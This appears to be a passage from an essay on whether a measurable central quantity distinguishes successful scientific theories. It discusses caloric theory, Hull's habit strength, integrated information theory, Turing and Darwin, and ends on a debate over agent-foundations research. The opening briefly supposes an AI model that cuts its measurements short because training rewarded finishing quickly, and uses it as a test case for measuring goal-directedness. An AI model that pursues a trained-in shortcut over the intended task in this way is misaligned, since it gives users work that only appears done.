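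The block tasks would suit such a test because researchers could calculate both goal-directedness and error-incoherence from repeated runs. A model that measures each block only once will build different towers from run to run, so its errors in tower height should look largely random. But if it measures only once because its developers trained it to finish quickly, it will take the same number of measurements every time. The same runs would then look like random failure at one goal or consistent pursuit of another, depending on whether the researchers recorded tower height or the number of measurements.

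## Whether a measurable quantity is necessary or sufficient

We have to look beyond thermodynamics and information theory to find out whether a measurable quantity distinguishes successful theories from failed ones. The caloric theory of heat is the closest comparison among the failures, because it was an alternative to thermodynamics and relied on many of the same measurements.

### Caloric

Around 1761 Joseph Black, who taught at Glasgow, measured the heat needed to melt ice. He hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed at 14 °F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, so melting took as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 140 degrees. He also mixed boiling water with an equal mass of ice and got water at 50 °F. The hot water had cooled by 162 degrees and the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting had taken the other 144 degrees' worth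 of heat. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, puts Black's average within about 2 per cent of the modern value.

Black stressed that one can measure heat without knowing what it is. Some of his contemporaries thought it was a fluid and others thought it was motion, but both groups assumed that the total amount never changes.

The caloric theory's central quantity was the heat a body contains. Mendoza quotes Siméon Denis Poisson's 1818 version of the theory in *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics*. Nobody could calculate the total heat in a gram of gas, but Poisson held that the excess over the heat in some standard state depended only on the gas's present pressure and density. Heat content therefore had an arbitrary zero, like Celsius temperature.

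The theory's most famous success was the speed of sound. Newton's formula gives 282 metres per second in air at 6 °C, but members of the French Academy had measured 337. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), explained that a sound wave squeezes latent caloric out of the air. This warms the air and makes it springier, and the vibrations are too fast for the heat to escape. He therefore multiplied Newton's speed by √(cₚ/cᵥ), where cₚ and cᵥ are the heat needed to warm the air by one degree at constant pressure and at constant volume.

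Laplace estimated the ratio from measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had cooled two equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at atmospheric pressure and the other at 1.36 times that pressure. The denser air gave out 1.24 times as much heat. By making an assumption about how much caloric air contains, Laplace got a ratio of 0.36/0.24 = 1.5, which raised the predicted speed to about 345 metres per second.

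Mendoza points out that Laplace's theorem follows from any theory of heat, so this result did not prove the caloric theory, as it had seemed to. The figure of 1.24 was also wrong. The compressed sample held 1.36 times as much air, and a gram of air needs almost the same heat at either pressure, so the figure should have been close to 1.36. Laplace's estimate would then have been 0.36/0.36 = 1, and his prediction would have stayed at Newton's 282, but he combined a false assumption with a bad measurement and got nearly the right answer.

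Laplace's theory also predicted that a gram of air needs less heat per degree at higher pressure. The same measurement apparently confirmed this, and Mendoza says it was a cornerstone of the theory for years. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell objected that Laplace had to add latent heat to the hypothesis and that the laws of latent heat then gave it no new support.

Count Rumford reported in 1798 that friction seemed to produce heat without limit. French physicists replied that rubbing releases only a tiny share of the caloric in a body. Joule's measurements were harder to explain away, and thermodynamics eventually showed that the theory's central quantity, the amount of heat in a body, does not exist. As in the earlier entropy example, a gas can take in different amounts of heat on two routes to the same state, so it has no fixed heat content. Black's figures are still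 accurate because melting ice does almost no work, and in such cases heat behaves as if it were conserved.

In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), Chang argues that the discarded beliefs about a material fluid were central to caloric theory's successes. He therefore rejects the view that the theory succeeded only through the parts that later physicists kept. His argument is compatible with Mendoza's point. The idea of latent caloric led Laplace to the theorem, even though the theorem does not need it.

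### Hull's habits

The psychologist Clark Hull wanted a theory of learning modelled on Newton's physics. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the tendency to respond is

E = H × D

where D is drive, which rises with hunger, and H is habit strength. Hull measured H in "habs", from 0 to 100. Each rewarded trial closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the share is a tenth, H is 10 habs after one trial, 19 after two and 65 after ten.

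Hull's evidence included rats that had learned to press a bar for food. When the food stopped, rats with more training kept pressing for longer, and training made more difference to rats that had gone 22 hours without food than to rats that had gone 3, as expected if H and D multiply. But taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the extra difference could disappear if one recorded the logarithm of the number of presses. So Hull needed to know that his measure of responding had at least an interval scale. He and his colleagues later tried to build such a scale from rats' reaction times.

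Leo Crespi found in 1942 that rats slowed down within a few trials when their reward became smaller. Hull had made reward size part of habit strength, which changes too gradually to explain this, so he later added a separate factor for incentive. In 1954 Sigmund Koch argued that Hull had tied his quantities too loosely to experiments for the equations to predict results as exactly as they seemed to. Most psychologists had abandoned the full system by the end of the 1960s, though later models still use the rule that learning closes a share of the remaining gap.

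### Integrated information

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with a number called Φ (phi). Zaeemzadeh and Tononi start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified, and look for matching physical properties. Φ is meant to measure how much a system acts as a whole.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, sets out an early version of the calculation:

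1. Cut the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Set A's inputs at random, hold B's fixed, and find the entropy of B's outputs.
3. Do the same in the other direction and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut. Φ is the total for the cut where the total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

Two switches that each copy the other's last position have a Φ of 2 bits. If neither affects the other, Φ is zero. Ten switches can be divided in two in 511 ways, and a hundred in about 6 × 10²⁹, so nobody can calculate Φ for a brain by checking every division, even with a complete wiring diagram.

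Aaronson objects that some very simple systems have an enormous Φ. In a small version of his example, the system takes four whole numbers from 0 to 100 as the coefficients of the polynomial *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³ and calculates its value at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Each number can carry log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Cutting off one number gives a total of 13.3 bits, and cutting the system in half gives 26.6. The two totals are equal when divided by the size of the smaller part, so the definition does not determine which is Φ.

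Aaronson removes the ambiguity by calculating only half of the values and outputting each one twice. The system now does less, but it has a definite Φ of 13.3 bits, half the information it holds. Φ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so a system with about 10¹⁴ inputs would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet it would only do the kind of arithmetic that corrects errors on compact discs. Gallager's low-density parity-check codes would also have a very high Φ.

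Tononi accepted the conclusion. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi replied that even a flat grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious if it were large enough. He argued that science often overturns common sense and that facts about the brain are a better test. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

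Aaronson answered that Tononi was relying on common sense about the cerebellum while rejecting it for the grid. He compared Φ to a new thermometer that reads lower in boiling water than in ice. Nobody would conclude that boiling water is cold, because we know what "hot" means from cases like boiling water.

A measure can correct the judgments it started from, as when people came to trust thermometers over their own skin. But they had many thermometers that roughly agreed with one another and with touch. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, notes that we have no independent meter for consciousness to calibrate a theory's predictions against. The objection therefore shows that nobody has a good reason to rely on Φ in cases so far from the ones used to support it, though it does not prove that the grid is unconscious.

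The largest experiment on the theory did not measure Φ. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues worked with supporters of two rival theories, who agreed in advance which results would count against them (*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2025). The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for between half a second and 1.5 seconds. Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the picture. The synchronization was brief, but some activity in those areas did last as long as the picture, which Tononi's side had also predicted. Supporters of the rival theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but the main analysis did not find one at any of the 655 electrodes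 there.

To test global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, Ferrante and colleagues chose predictions about brain areas because the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They acknowledge that a theorist could respond by changing the brain areas and keeping the mathematics. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that other theories share the failed predictions, so the results are evidence against a type of prediction more than against a particular theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates.

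### Computability and natural selection

In 1936 Turing asked what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He reduced the work to a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, and proved that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems. The best known is deciding whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so H cannot exist.

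Turing's theory of computability has no unit and no measurement, because a problem is either computable or not. Turing instead supported his definition by showing that it covers the same functions as a very different one that Alonzo Church had proposed. Quantities such as the number of steps a calculation needs became central only in the 1960s.

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin calculated that one pair of elephants could have 15 million living descendants after five centuries if enough of their young survived. But his theory had no quantity for the strength of selection, and he did not know how inheritance works. J. B. S. Haldane and others supplied the mathematics in the 1920s. In an organism with one copy of each gene, if carriers of a variant leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation.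 The variant therefore takes about 460 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half.

Natural selection is a weaker counterexample than computability. Most biologists accepted common descent within a couple of decades of Darwin publishing his theory, but many doubted until the 1930s that selection was the main cause of evolution. Selection was the part of the theory that needed a measurable quantity, and it became widely accepted only after it had one.

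Darwin's theory also faced a quantitative objection that turned out to be wrong. Thomson calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that its crust solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago, and he later favoured the low end of that range, which seemed too little time for natural selection. His physics was far more quantitative than Darwin's biology, but his estimate was much too low, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He had assumed that heat moves through the Earth's solid interior only by conduction, and he did not know about radioactivity.

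### What a few cases can settle

The table needs an example of a theory that had no measurable quantity and failed. Hans Driesch's theory of the early 1900s fits well. It held that a life force called entelechy directs the growth of embryos, and Driesch insisted that entelechy was not a quantity.

| | Succeeded | Failed or still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Had a defined quantity early | Thermodynamics, information theory | Caloric theory, Hull's theory of learning, integrated information theory (disputed) |
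| Had none at first | Computability, natural selection | Driesch's entelechy |

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all theories. Computability shows that a measurable quantity is not necessary, and caloric theory shows that it is not sufficient. The other two cases in the top right cell are weaker evidence, because Hull's scale was doubtful and nobody can compute Φ for a brain.

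Heat content was never a proper quantity, since different routes to the same state give different values. Someone could defend the mark on those grounds, but physicists learned this by finding out that the theory was wrong. If a quantity has to agree under every method that anyone will ever try, only correct theories can pass, and the test can't help us judge a theory in advance.

The table cannot show how much a quantity helps. Two of the five theories in the top row succeeded, as did two of the three in the bottom row, but these fractions don't estimate success rates, because the theories were chosen to illustrate the four possibilities. Even a complete list of famous successes would not give a rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 theories have a quantity early on, and that 20 of those succeed, along with 8 of the other 800. Having a quantity then raises the chance of success from 1 per cent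 to 10 per cent. A historian who looked only at the 28 successes would find that 71 per cent of them had a quantity, but might not notice that 90 per cent of the theories with a quantity had failed. An estimate would need a list of theories drawn up by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

### Hindsight

In 1820, choosing the theory with a measurable central quantity would have meant choosing the wrong theory of heat. Mendoza describes the caloric theory of that decade as highly mathematical, with respectable experiments behind it, while people who thought heat was motion rarely wrote down an equation. In the 1940s, the same test would have meant choosing Hull's theory over that of Edward Tolman, who thought rats form a "cognitive map" of a maze but had no unit for measuring one. In 1971 neuroscientists reported cells in the rat's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular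 place, and Tolman's idea now looks like the better guess.

A quantity that survives comes to seem inevitable, partly because textbooks leave out its rivals. Few people now learn about Thomson's 1848 temperature scale or MacKay's unit of information. Names can also mislead. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we would say about caloric if physicists had kept the word. In Carnot's ideal engine, entropy passes from the hot side to the cold side without loss, as Carnot thought caloric did. If Clausius had called entropy "caloric", people might now cite caloric as a quantity that theorists got right from the start and later refined.

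### The dispute over agent foundations

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the field lacks an understanding of information we already have, rather than data. People have spent their lives among agents, and the mathematics of computation is already known. The work differs from ordinary mathematics because its definitions have to fit something real, and from ordinary science because Altair cannot think of an experiment that would help at this stage. In reply to critics, Altair denied wanting to avoid all contact with reality. A little more than three years of work had not yet produced a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to test.

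The block towers in the previous section support part of this. Whether a model that measures too little is failing at one goal or pursuing another is a conceptual question, so more runs would not settle it.

The longest critical reply to *Agent foundations* came from an anonymous reader, who argued that a proof shows only what follows from a definition. For every mathematical model that fits the world, there are many equally elegant ones that do not, and we can tell them apart only by observation. People resemble ideal agents in some ways and not in others, and which ones is an empirical question. The critic also thought that computation might be an unusually easy concept to formalize, so success there is little evidence that agency can be formalized too. Another reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which studies energies that no experiment can reach.

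Several readers defended the approach. One pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few conceptual advances, including Turing's and Shannon's, account for a large share of scientific progress. Cole Wyeth had correctly predicted from theory that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, though Wyeth called the connection loose. Richard Ngo, whom the critic had quoted as a sceptic, replied that he had changed his mind and now thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

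Both sides overstate their precedents. The critic wrote that theory without experiments has "failed universally", but Turing's 1936 paper is an exception. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic, and Altair admitted not being very confident. The readers were right about the paper's aim, but "computer" then meant a person who did calculations for a living, so Turing could still check his definition against familiar work.

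Altair also mentions that nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try, but this is a better argument for measurement than for theory. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, it built about thirty smaller piles to measure how many new neutrons each neutron produced. Physicists' theory failed for the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Altair's other example, cosmology, shows that a science can do without experiments, but cosmologists still depend on telescopes.

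Mateusz Bagiński, another reader, suggested that agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research, where surprising observations often come before theory. For example, biologists knew for decades that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, before anyone derived the rule from how blood vessels branch.

Turing's example supports working on concepts first, but it also shows what progress looked like without a number. Within months, he and Church had independent definitions that agreed on which functions are computable. Definitions of goal-directedness do not yet agree about a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. MEG gives it the highest possible score, the same as a mouse that always runs towards the cheese. The formula of Everitt and colleagues gives it −1 if it could have reached the cheese every time.
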